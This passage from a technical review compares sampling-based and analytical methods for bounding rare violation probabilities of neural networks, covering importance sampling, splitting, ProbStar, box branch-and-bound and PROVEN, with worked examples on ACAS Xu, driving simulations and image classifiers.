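Sampling around both regions would fix the estimate in the example, but the tester must first know where they are. For bell-curve inputs, the theory of dominating points describes which centres the tester needs. In one dimension, a failure further out than the sampling centre gets a smaller weight than a failure at the centre, and a failure on the near side gets a larger one. In several dimensions, if the spread is the same in every direction and the sampling centre is the most probable failing input, the boundary is the plane through that input at right angles to the line from the middle of the bell curve. Failures beyond the plane have small weights, but those on the near side can have enormous ones, so each group of near-side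 failures needs its own centre. These centres are the dominating points.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure that finds all of these points for a network of ReLU units. Each unit is either on or off, so an optimisation program can represent the network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable per unit. The program finds the most probable failing input, removes everything beyond its plane and searches what remains for the next one. The search ends when the solver proves that no failing input is left. The tester then samples from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each point.

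The tester cannot overlook a region with this procedure, because the last step is a formal proof, but the procedure therefore has the computational limits of formal verification. The most realistic test used a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, which sorted telescope images into gamma rays and background. For noise around a single data point, the search found 217 dominating points, and 50,000 samples gave tight confidence intervals. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and may have vastly more dominating points. The theory also requires inputs that follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, so it does not directly cover uniform noise.

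### An estimate meant to err on the high side

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, aims to overestimate the failure probability $p$ rather than underestimate it when the tester cannot find the exact failure region. The tester first collects inputs with any rare-event method, records which ones fail, and trains a small neural network to separate the failing inputs from the rest. The tester then enlarges the predicted failure region until it is certain to contain every real failure, finds the enlarged region's dominating points, and estimates its probability by importance sampling. Since the enlarged region contains the real one, the result is at least $p$, apart from sampling error.

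The certainty comes from assuming that if an input fails, any input that is more extreme in every coordinate also fails. This is called orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, if the input (3, 2) is safe, every input between (0, 0) and (3, 2) is safe too. Each safe sample therefore rules out failures in a rectangle, and the method treats everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure.

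The first test had two inputs, two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$. The cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts its sampling distribution towards the failures, found only one of the two points when it used a single bell curve. Its estimate was then about 50% too low, although its reported error was mostly below 5%. It performed well with two bell curves. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. The upper and lower bounds from Deep-PrAE always enclosed the true value.

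The second test simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the leading car's acceleration. A standard car-following formula, not a neural network, controlled the following car. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash probability is below $10^{-8}$ takes about 1,000 simulation runs, or 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

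Monotonicity is plausible here, because if the second car crashes when the leader brakes hard, it will normally crash when the leader brakes harder. Arief and colleagues plotted pairs of five of the 15 inputs, and the plots support the assumption but don't prove it. The assumption makes little sense for pixels, because noise that makes a network mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist need not do so when every pixel moves further in the same direction. Without monotonicity, the cleared rectangles may contain failures, so the result may not be an upper bound. The guarantee also describes only how the number of samples grows as failures become rarer, not how many a particular system needs.

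### A bound that holds at a known sample size

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, supply such a number. They draw a share $\lambda$ of the inputs from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the ordinary input model. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, wherever the failures are. With $\hat V$ for the sample variance of the weighted results, the upper confidence bound is

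$$p_U = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)(1-\lambda)}.$$

This bound is correct in the two-region example. If the tester draws 5,000 inputs around 4.75 and 5,000 from the ordinary model, no draw reaches the lower region in 61% of runs. The estimate in those runs is again about $10^{-6}$, but the 95% bound is 0.0017, which is above the true value of 0.0001.

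The drawback is the last term of the formula, which is $17.2/n$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, even if the estimate and the variance are both zero. Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ therefore takes at least 17 million draws, whereas plain sampling needs 3 million if it finds no failures. The bound is tighter than plain sampling's only when $n$ is so large that plain sampling would produce roughly 100 failures. It then narrows in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Dietrich and colleagues observed both rates in a simulation of one car braking behind another. The method is therefore useful for measuring a moderate failure probability precisely, but it doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to show that a probability is very small.

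No method can reduce the number of network calls needed for a reliable rare-event estimate if it only calls the network and assumes nothing about it. Suppose we divide the input region into a million parts, each with a probability of $10^{-6}$, and apply the method to a network that never fails. If the method calls the network 10,000 times, it visits at most 10,000 parts, so there is at least one part that it visits in no more than 1% of runs. Now suppose a second network fails everywhere in that part but behaves like the first elsewhere. The method can't tell the two apart until it visits the part, so in at least 99% of runs it treats the second network as if it never failed.

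For any method, there is a failure region of probability $p$ that $n$ calls find with probability at most $np$. Failures in real networks are usually easier to find, because the network's scores tend to rise as inputs get closer to a failure. But a method that supports a claimed failure probability of $10^{-10}$ with a few thousand calls relies almost entirely on that tendency.

### A truck, and failures without a frequency

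Some studies use similar search methods without estimating a probability. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway while artificial noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

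They compared three ways to choose the noise. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 simulated episodes, which took 26 hours. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose noise that leads to a collision, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous noise, caused nine collisions in 300 episodes. Four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck had to react, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the truck's planning software.

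The study finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur, because it never reweights its collisions, despite having "importance sampling" in its title. The 94.6% is the success rate of a program trained to cause crashes, not a crash rate for the truck. Only the plain sample supports a statement about $p$. By the rule of three, 2,000 episodes without a collision put $p$ below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, for this manoeuvre and this noise. The noise model came from an assumed upper limit on sensor error, not from measurements.

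The study also shows that reweighting the collisions would not have been enough, because nearly all the failures from adaptive stress testing followed a single pattern, a problem called mode collapse. An estimate based on them would have left out every other kind of collision. The diffusion method found far fewer failures, but they were more varied and more probable.

### How splitting misses a region

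Multilevel splitting repeatedly keeps the inputs with the highest scores and moves them in small random steps. The tester doesn't have to choose a sampling distribution, but the method can miss a region in much the same way. Suppose the score in the two-region example rises steadily as the input goes from 0 to 4.75. On the negative side, the score stays at its lowest value until just before −3.72, where it jumps to zero. With 1,000 copies and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring 10%, the first level discards every copy below about 1.28, except any that already lie below −3.72.

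In about 90% of runs, no copy starts in the lower region, and the estimate is about $10^{-6}$. In the other 10%, a copy starts there, survives every level and multiplies. Because one of the 1,000 copies started there, the estimate is about $10^{-3}$. The average over many runs is correct, but almost no run comes near the true value of $10^{-4}$. Ten independent runs would all give the low estimate of about $10^{-6}$ 37% of the time.

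Larger steps would solve the problem if the network had only one input variable, because a copy could jump from one side to the other. With thousands of pixels, a large random step nearly always lowers the score below the level, so the algorithm has to take small steps.

Engineers found the same behaviour in more realistic functions. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes a test function of two variables on which splitting reaches the failure region and stops normally without exploring its most probable part. Over 100 runs, the estimates cluster around two separate values. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives more counterexamples based on the shape of the score.

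Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that a properly implemented version of adaptive multilevel splitting, applied to simulated paths of a random process, gives estimates that are correct on average whatever score the tester uses. In their experiments, however, confidence intervals from different scores sometimes did not overlap when there were too few runs. Researchers call this "apparent bias".

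### Nine wrong certificates

Tit and colleagues' proof of the stated error rate for their Last Particle test holds only in the limit as the number of random steps per replacement goes to infinity. They compared the test with a complete verifier on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using two copies, 40 steps and a critical probability of $10^{-50}$.

The comparison covered 45 networks and five rules, or 225 cases. The verifier proved the rule in 107 cases, disproved it in 112 and reached no verdict in six. Last Particle certified all 107 proved cases, but also nine of the disproved ones. Tit and colleagues attribute these nine errors to a critical probability that was not low enough, and add that ten repeated runs gave exactly the same decisions. If they are right, the networks can fail in those nine cases, but with a probability below $10^{-50}$, so the certificates are correct as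 statements about $p$.

The size of such a failure region makes this doubtful. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so under a uniform input model a cubic region with probability $10^{-50}$ has sides $10^{-10}$ of each input's range. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, which is 600 times the side of the cube if each input has a range of about 1. With that spacing across the whole range, there are about $10^{36}$ different inputs, and a single failing one has a probability of about $10^{-36}$. That is $10^{14}$ times the critical probability, so an ideal version of the test would almost never certify a network with one failing input.

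The ten identical runs make the explanation even less likely. When $p$ is exactly $10^{-50}$, the test is designed to pass the network in only a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. To have an even chance of passing ten times in a row, the network would need a $p$ of about $10^{-60}$ or less, which corresponds to a cube with a side of $10^{-12}$.

A missed region would explain the results more simply. With two copies, the method always restarts the worse copy from the better one, so after the first replacement both copies descend from the same random input. If the score has a peak below zero, the copies can climb it and get stuck. The algorithm then rejects nearly every step but still counts each replacement, and it issues a certificate after a fixed number of them. A stuck run therefore ends with a certificate, just as a run on a safe network does. The version by Webb and colleagues has a similar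 weakness, because it returns zero when its running estimate falls below the floor.

The published results don't show which explanation is right. Floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero, so a tiny region there is possible. A verifier that works with a small numerical tolerance might also reject a case where the score only just reaches zero. A tester could settle most cases by sampling small cubes around the verifier's counterexample. If half the inputs in a cube with a side of one thousandth of the range broke the rule, $p$ would be at least $5 \times 10^{-16}$, and the certificate would be wrong.

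### Checks for an assessor

The easiest check is to run plain sampling alongside the faster method. In the two-region example, 100,000 ordinary draws produce about ten failures. If the failure probability were really $10^{-6}$, ten runs of that size would produce only one failure on average. Each run takes ten seconds at 10,000 images a second. With $n$ draws, plain sampling exposes only failure regions with a probability well above $1/n$, so it cannot support a claim of $10^{-10}$ by itself.

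The assessor can also ask for many independent starts, more copies, more steps and a second score. If 300 independent starts all lead to the same group of failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that any other given group is reached from less than 1% of starts. But a group reached from few starts may still contain most of the failure probability. In the splitting example, only one starting copy in 10,000 leads to the lower region, which contains 99% of the failure probability.

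In adversarial search, the assessor runs gradient attacks from many starting points and checks whether they find failures far from those in the original test. Each new failure can become a centre for importance sampling. An attack that finds nothing new is weak evidence that no other failures exist, since attacks can converge on one pattern, as adaptive stress testing did with the truck. Attacks also don't measure how large a failure region is. Sampling small cubes works with five inputs, but in a picture with 3,072 values, a cube with half the side of the input region fills only about $10^{-925}$ of it.

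A tester can also try the method on problems with known answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They changed a model's weights so that it produced a rare output more often, reweighted the results and compared them with independently calculated probabilities for more than 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$ on a small model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error of repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. They reported this measure instead of the usual average squared error because a limited number of runs can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate the average.

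For small classifiers, a complete verifier can supply known answers against which to check a sampler. Webb and colleagues' splitting, with 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps, missed none of the breakable rules in their benchmark, whereas the test of Tit and colleagues, with two copies and 40 steps, missed nine out of 112. The benchmarks differ, so the settings may not be the only cause, but the assessor should require the final test to use the same settings as the comparison. This check works only on networks the verifier can handle, and a sampler that finds every failure on networks with five inputs may still miss some on networks with thousands.

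## Can the probability be bounded by analysing the network instead of sampling it?

A sampling method can miss a group of failures because it runs the network only on the inputs it draws. An analyst who has the network's weights can instead follow the whole input region through the network, work out which part of it breaks the rule, and calculate the probability of that part. Rare failures are then no harder to find than common ones, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of units in the network, the number of input values, or both.

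### Star sets

A star set describes a region by a starting point, a list of directions and some limits on how far to go along them:

$$\Theta = \{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d\,\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are the generator vectors, and the linear inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ restrict the coefficients $\alpha_i$. For the region of all images within 8 brightness steps of the pedestrian photograph, the centre is the photograph, each pixel value has its own generator, and every coefficient lies between −8 and 8.

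Star sets suit networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Between the ReLU units, such a network has only linear layers. A linear layer that turns $x$ into $Wx+b$ moves the centre to $Wc+b$ and each generator to $Wv_i$, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. At each ReLU unit, the analyst solves two small optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest values that can arrive there:

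- If the value is never negative, the star stays as it is.
- If the value is never positive, the analyst sets that coordinate to zero.
- If the value can have either sign, the analyst splits the star in two. One part gets the extra inequality that the value is at least zero. The other gets the opposite inequality and a zero in that coordinate.

Every piece that reaches the output still uses the original coefficients, so its inequalities define exactly which inputs lead to it.

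In the worst case, every unit doubles the number of pieces. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 units, which would allow $2^{300}$ pieces, but the actual counts are far smaller. In tests of *NNV* (2020), an earlier star-set tool that gives only yes-or-no answers, seven of these networks produced between 500 and 70,631 pieces, and the analysis took between 3 seconds and almost 7 minutes.

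Hoang-Dung Tran's group introduced the probabilistic star, or ProbStar, in 2023 to get probabilities as well. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines it as a star set whose coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Its probability is the chance that coefficients drawn from this distribution satisfy all the inequalities. In practice, the analyst also cuts off the Gaussian's tails to bound the region.

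If the unsafe outputs are those with $Hy \le g$, each output piece $j$ contributes the coefficients that satisfy both its own inequalities and the unsafe ones. The pieces overlap only at their edges, which have zero probability, so the analyst can add them up:

$$p = \sum_j P\big(C_j\alpha \le d_j,\;\; HV_j\,\alpha \le g - Hc_j\big), \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where $V_j$ is the matrix of the piece's generators.

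### One unit, step by step

Suppose a network has one standard normal input $x$ and one unit, $y = \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$. The network breaks the rule if $y \ge 3$.

1. The input star has centre 0, generator 1 and no inequalities, so $x = \alpha$.
2. The linear layer turns it into a star with centre −1 and generator 2.
3. The value $2\alpha - 1$ can have either sign, so the star splits. For $\alpha \ge 0.5$ the output is $2\alpha-1$, and this piece has probability 0.3085. For $\alpha \le 0.5$ the output is 0, with probability 0.6915.
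4. In the positive piece, $y \ge 3$ adds the inequality $\alpha \ge 2$, which leaves a probability of 0.0228. In the zero piece, $y \ge 3$ is impossible.

The violation probability is therefore 0.0228. A tester who draws 10,000 random inputs would see about 228 failures, with a standard deviation of 15, and so would usually estimate $p$ between 0.020 and 0.026.

The difference is greater for rare failures. If the rule is broken only when $y \ge 11$, the last inequality becomes $\alpha \ge 6$ and $p$ is $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$. The analysis still has two pieces and takes no longer, but plain sampling would need billions of draws.

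### Discarding improbable pieces

An analyst can save time by dropping any piece whose probability falls below a chosen threshold at some layer, without following it further. Since nobody knows whether a dropped piece would have led to failures, its probability counts towards the upper bound but not the lower one:

$$\sum_{\text{kept}} P(\text{unsafe part}) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \sum_{\text{kept}} P(\text{unsafe part}) + \sum_{\text{dropped}} P(\text{piece}).$$

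With a threshold of 0.35 in the one-unit example, the analyst would drop the positive piece and learn only that $p$ lies between 0 and 0.3085. Dropping pieces never makes the bounds wrong, but dropping many small pieces can leave a large gap between the bounds.

Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, a 2025 tool that includes ProbStar, tried both versions on ACAS Xu networks. Three of them work at Toyota's North American research division. They computed bounds for 90 combinations of network, rule and threshold in about 24 hours on 16 processor cores, with individual runs taking between 5 seconds and 2 hours. Two of the networks show how the threshold affects the result:

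| Network and rule | Pieces dropped | Output pieces | Violation probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6, rule 2 | None | 376,352 | 0.0000091 | 1,287 s |
| 1-6, rule 2 | Below $10^{-5}$ | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.0538 | 228 s |
| 1-7, rule 3 | None | 500 | 0.98657 | 7.5 s |
| 1-7, rule 3 | Below $10^{-5}$ | 190 | 0.98497 to 0.98531 | 6.6 s |

For network 1-6, dropping pieces made the analysis almost six times faster but raised the upper bound to nearly 6,000 times its value in the full analysis. An assessor with a critical probability of 0.001 would accept the network based on the full analysis but could not decide based on the shortened one.

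### How exact is "exact"?

The probabilities in the table cover only the part of the Gaussian inside the input region. Five independent Gaussian inputs all lie within three standard deviations of their means with probability 0.98657, which is also the table's figure for network 1-7. That network therefore breaks rule 3 on every input in the region, and all ten million of Tran and colleagues' random draws failed. The analysis gives no information about inputs outside the region, which have a probability of 1.3%. Tran and colleagues therefore give a separate maximum that counts all of these inputs as unsafe, which raises the bound for network 1-6 from 0.0000091 to 0.0134.

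The sampling results for network 1-6 don't fit the full analysis. Ten million random draws produced four failures, a violation probability of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, but the analysis gave $p = 9.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which would produce about 91. Chance can't explain the difference, because the 95% upper confidence bound from four failures is $9.2 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of the "exact" value. Tran and colleagues don't discuss the gap. The draws may have come from a different distribution, or the probabilities of the pieces may be wrong. The 80,621 unsafe pieces have an average probability of only $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, so an average error of about that size per piece would be enough to explain the gap.

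The results for network 1-7 suggest that the calculation is at least part of the problem. The full value of 0.98657 should lie between the bounds from the shortened analysis, but it is above the upper bound of 0.98531.

The likely weak point is the Gaussian integral. With a single coefficient, the normal distribution function gives the probability of a piece. With several coefficients and many inequalities there is no such formula, so the tool has to integrate the Gaussian density numerically over a many-sided region. Statisticians usually do this with random or quasi-random points, which introduces error. An "exact" ProbStar result therefore lists every piece but only approximates each piece's probability, and the table of results includes no error margin for that approximation.

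Tran's group also applied ProbStars to adaptive cruise control, in which a network keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. One controller, with five layers of 20 units, met a timed safety rule with probability 0.9512 over every period tested, from 10 to 50 time steps. The analysis took 2 to 29 seconds. The rule probably holds for every starting condition the analysis covered, because the result didn't change with the period, and 0.9512 is also the probability that four independent Gaussian values all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means. The other 4.9% would then be starting conditions that the analysis left out.

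In another cruise-control example, Tran calculated the probability that the gap to the car ahead becomes unsafe at some point and stays unsafe for the next five steps. The result was 0.0190 to 0.0191 within 20 steps, but 0.0121 to 0.0125 within 30. An event can't become less likely when it has more time to happen, so either the two calculations used different settings or at least one of the intervals is wrong.

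### Boxes instead of stars

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, avoid the difficult integral by dividing the input space into boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which have formulas for the common distributions. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the analyst adds a linear layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

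The algorithm keeps a list of undecided boxes and works on the most probable ones first. For each box, it calculates a guaranteed range for the score. If the whole range breaks the rule, the box's probability goes into the lower bound on $p$. If the whole range obeys the rule, the box's probability comes off the upper bound. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in two and tries again. With Boetius and colleagues' rules for where to cut, the one-unit network goes as follows:

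| Cut | What it settles | Bounds on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | Safe below 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| $x = 1$ | Safe from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1587 |
| $x = 2$ | Unsafe above 2 | 0.0228 to 0.1587 |
| $x = 1.5$ | Safe from 1 to 1.5 | 0.0228 to 0.0668 |
| $x = 1.75$ | Safe from 1.5 to 1.75 | 0.0228 to 0.0401 |

Both bounds are valid at every step, so the analyst can stop the algorithm at any time. Boetius and colleagues prove that it eventually decides whether $p$ meets a threshold, except in special cases such as when $p$ equals the threshold. They leave floating-point rounding errors for later work.

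They tested rule 2 on three ACAS Xu networks with a uniform input model, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. For network 4-3, the bounds were 0.17% to 2.92% after ten seconds and 1.12% to 1.75% after an hour. A tool that computes the exact share had taken almost nine hours to get 1.43%. A third tool, ε-ProVe, gave a 99.9% confidence bound of 3.61% in about a minute.

Plain sampling would have been quicker and given a narrower interval. A million random draws would put $p$ between about 1.41% and 1.45% at 95% confidence, and at 10,000 draws a second that takes less than two minutes. For failures this common, branch and bound takes an hour and gives a wider interval, but it removes the 5% chance that the interval is wrong. It becomes more attractive when $p$ is so small that sampling finds no failures.

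The number of inputs is the main obstacle. Halving a box along every input gives 32 boxes with five inputs, 512 with nine, and about $10^{925}$ for a small colour picture. Boetius and colleagues measured the effect on networks of ten units that predict a person's income from census data. The analysis took less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. The size of the network mattered much less. Even a layer of 10,000 units barely changed the time, although the larger networks had not learned anything more complicated than the small ones.

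Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to choose the cuts. Their method draws sample inputs in a box, keeps mostly those close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a decision tree to them. It cuts the box along the branches of the tree and checks each new box with a sound bounding method. Because the samples only decide where to cut, missing a failure region makes the bounds wider but still correct, whereas importance sampling would give an estimate that is too low.

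On nine ACAS Xu networks, the new method left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 between its lower and upper bounds, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar. It took 47 to 386 seconds on a GPU, while ProbStar took 145 to 747 seconds on a CPU. A basic version of branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This baseline probably understates how well Boetius and colleagues' algorithm performs, because they usually choose the side by estimating which cut will help most. The new method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which ProbStar can't handle because it relies on splitting the network into linear pieces.

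The bounds were much wider on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. For one of four combinations of network and rule, Li and colleagues narrowed the gap between the bounds to 0.079. For another, their gap was still 0.65, and ProbStar's was 0.72. Intervals that wide are of no use to an assessor, and even 100 random draws would give a narrower confidence interval.

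When Li and colleagues ran ProbStar on network 1-6 with rule 2, they found that $p$ was between 0.0028 and 0.066. This range excludes the value of 0.0000091 from Tran and colleagues' full analysis, possibly because the two studies used different Gaussian distributions.

### Straight-line bounds and PROVEN

A picture has too many pixel values to cut into boxes. PROVEN, which Lily Weng and her co-authors published in 2019, is the origin of a different approach that avoids cutting altogether. It builds on a standard technique from formal verification, linear bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU unit by a straight line that is always above it and another that is always below it. Combining these lines through the layers gives a linear function $a \cdot x + b$ that is never less than the network's score anywhere in the region. The network can only break the rule where this linear function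 is at least zero. If the noise is Gaussian, centred on the image $x_0$ and with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, the linear function also has a Gaussian distribution, and

$$p \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{a\cdot x_0 + b}{\sigma\,\lVert a\rVert}\right) + \delta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\delta$ is the probability of noise outside the region where the lines are valid.

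The calculation is fast because it needs only one pass, but the lines can be far from the real function. In the one-unit example with $x$ limited to the range from −3 to 3, the ReLU's input lies between −7 and 5. The lowest straight line above the ReLU then reaches 3 at $x = 0.6$ instead of $x = 2$. The resulting bound on $p$ is 0.276, twelve times the true value.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) removes this looseness step by step. It chooses a unit whose input can be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. Within each case the unit is exactly linear, so the lines fit better. One split solves the one-unit example exactly. The algorithm repeatedly splits the case with the widest bounds until it can decide whether $p$ is below a threshold. Because it splits on units rather than inputs, it is not affected by the number of pixels in the way that box methods are.

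They compared the methods with a time limit of two minutes per case and a threshold of 5% on $p$. PROVEN's code isn't public, so they wrote their own version. The table shows the share of cases that each method decided, using the better of their two splitting strategies:

| Networks | Input values | PROVEN | Box cutting | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
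| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium competition networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Box cutting is clearly better for networks with few inputs, and splitting units is better for pictures. However, the tests on pictures were easy in two other respects. For CIFAR-10, Wang and Tsiotras chose the noise so that 99.7% of it lies in a ball of radius 0.01. If this is a Euclidean ball on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about a twentieth of one brightness step, far below what a camera produces. The tests also required only that the correct label beat one other, randomly chosen label, which is weaker than requiring the label to stay the same.

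BaB-prob also relies on sampling. The algorithm is sound in theory, but each case comes with a list of inequalities, so its probability is a Gaussian integral over a many-sided region, as in ProbStar. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each integral from 100,000 random samples and use a concentration inequality to calculate the confidence in the final decision. More than 99.5% of their decisions had a stated confidence above 99.99%.

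Two details make this figure less certain. The formula needs the true variance of each estimate, but the program uses the estimated variance. If none of 100,000 samples fails, the estimated variance is zero and the formula supports a bound on $p$ of 0.00006, while the exact no-failure rule gives 0.00009. The program also keeps splitting until the confidence is high enough, without correcting for the repeated testing. Neither detail matters much at a threshold of 5%, but both would matter for rare failures. The sampling also removes the main advantage of analysis, since 100,000 samples can't support a claim of $10^{-6}$.

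### When the input distribution is only partly known

All these methods assume one exact input distribution. Goubault and Putot's 2024 method instead covers a family of distributions at once. According to Tran and colleagues, it uses Dempster–Shafer arithmetic, in which the analyst assigns probabilities to sets of values without specifying how the probability is spread within each set.

Suppose the analyst of the one-unit network knows only that $x$ is above 2.25 with probability 0.0122 and between 1.75 and 2.25 with probability 0.0278. Every input above 2.25 breaks the rule, so $p$ is at least 0.0122. The interval from 1.75 to 2.25 contains both safe and unsafe inputs, and all of its probability might fall on the unsafe ones, so $p$ is at most 0.0401. These bounds hold for every distribution with these two probabilities.

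A talk in the seminar series of SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, gives examples of suitable inputs. One is a Gaussian whose mean and variance are known only within limits, and another is a sensor reading equal to an unknown value in some range plus random noise. If the mean of $x$ in the one-unit network could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, $p$ would lie between 0.018 and 0.029.

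Tran and colleagues say the method gives guaranteed results for ReLU networks and handles a much broader class of inputs than ProbStar's Gaussians. Its interval is wider, which is appropriate if the tester doesn't know the distribution. The guarantee still depends on the true distribution belonging to the chosen family.

### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method, combines sampling with linear bound propagation, which needs the range of possible input values for each unit. Guaranteed ranges widen from layer to layer, and in deep networks they are often too wide to prove anything. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs from the region, records the lowest and highest value at each unit, and uses these narrower ranges in the verifier. The linear bounds then fit more closely, so the verifier can confirm the rule in cases where it would otherwise return "unknown".

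The result isn't a proof, because an input that the tester didn't draw can push a unit outside its sampled range. The tester can state, with a certain confidence, that the range covers at least a certain fraction of the region. The arithmetic is the same as for a test with one allowed failure. After 4,742 independent draws, the tester can be 95% confident that a new draw has a probability of less than 0.001 of falling outside the range of one particular unit.

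The guarantee does not cover the remaining fraction, where the lines may be wrong and the network may fail. Rare failures are likely to be in that fraction, since inputs that cause unusual outputs often cause unusual values inside the network too.

A network also has many units, and an input is covered only if every unit stays within its range. The simplest way to combine 1,000 units is to divide both the missed fraction and the accepted chance of error by 1,000. Keeping the total missed fraction below 0.001 at 95% confidence then takes about 12.5 million draws. More careful statistics would reduce this number, but 2,995 draws without a failure are already enough to show that $p$ is below 0.001 at the same confidence. Sampled ranges may help an engineer find where a verifier's own ranges are too loose, but they are an indirect way to bound a violation probability.

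### Which results are proofs

The methods differ in what could still make their answer wrong, even when the input model is correct:

| Method | Networks in the tests | What could make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ProbStar, in StarV | Up to 9 inputs and 300 units, ReLU or similar | Error in the Gaussian integrals |
| Box cutting | Up to 9 inputs, most activation functions | Rounding errors |
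| PROVEN | Image classifiers with 3,072 inputs | Rounding errors |
| BaB-prob | Image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, ReLU | Sampling error in the probabilities |
| Goubault and Putot's method | ReLU networks | A true distribution outside the family |
| PT-LiRPA | Networks that linear bound propagation can handle | Failures outside the sampled ranges |

Only box cutting and PROVEN come close to a proof about $p$, and Goubault and Putot's method gives one for a family of distributions. Even these proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the processor in a car rounds every number, often to very few digits.

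None of the methods is ready for the network that labels pedestrians. The largest inputs in these tests had 3,072 values, and a camera image has hundreds of times as many. StarV can give yes-or-no proofs for the much larger VGG-16. In its hardest test, however, only 3,000 pixels varied, each by up to a thousandth of a brightness step, and the proof took more than two hours. The methods are better suited to other parts of a car, such as a cruise controller that receives only a few distances and speeds.

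A tester can also make an image problem smaller by choosing an input model with few random variables. If only the photograph's overall brightness and contrast vary, the input region has two dimensions, however many pixels there are. The tester can write this region as a centre with two generators, or put a linear layer in front of the network that turns the two random numbers into a picture. Boxes would then need to be cut along only two dimensions, although the bounds for each box could still be loose in a deep network. Independent noise in every pixel can't be reduced this way, so the violation probability sampled in the earlier examples would have no analytical counterpart.

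## What if the assumed input distribution is wrong?

Whether the tester estimates $p$ by sampling or calculates it, the result depends on the assumed input distribution, and the confidence level doesn't account for error in that assumption. Ten million noisy copies drawn from the wrong distribution give a precise estimate of the failure rate for noise that the camera doesn't produce.

In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues tested their ordinary ResNet-18 not only with uniform noise but also with Gaussian and Laplace noise, which resembles Gaussian noise but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The average violation probabilities differ widely:

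| Noise limit (brightness from 0 to 1) | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.08 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.12 | 52.9% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

An assessor who accepts an average of up to 3% at the lowest noise limit would pass this network under uniform noise and reject it under the other two. Drawing more samples wouldn't resolve this, because each figure is correct for its own input model.

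### Why testers choose uniform or Gaussian noise

Of the 15 studies in Zhao's overview, 12 disturb pixels with random noise within a fixed limit. Only two use changes such as rotation, and one changes the characters of a text prompt. Pixel noise is convenient because it needs no camera measurements, is quick to generate, and covers the same input region that attacks and verifiers use. Gaussian noise also gives simple formulas for linear functions, which PROVEN relies on.

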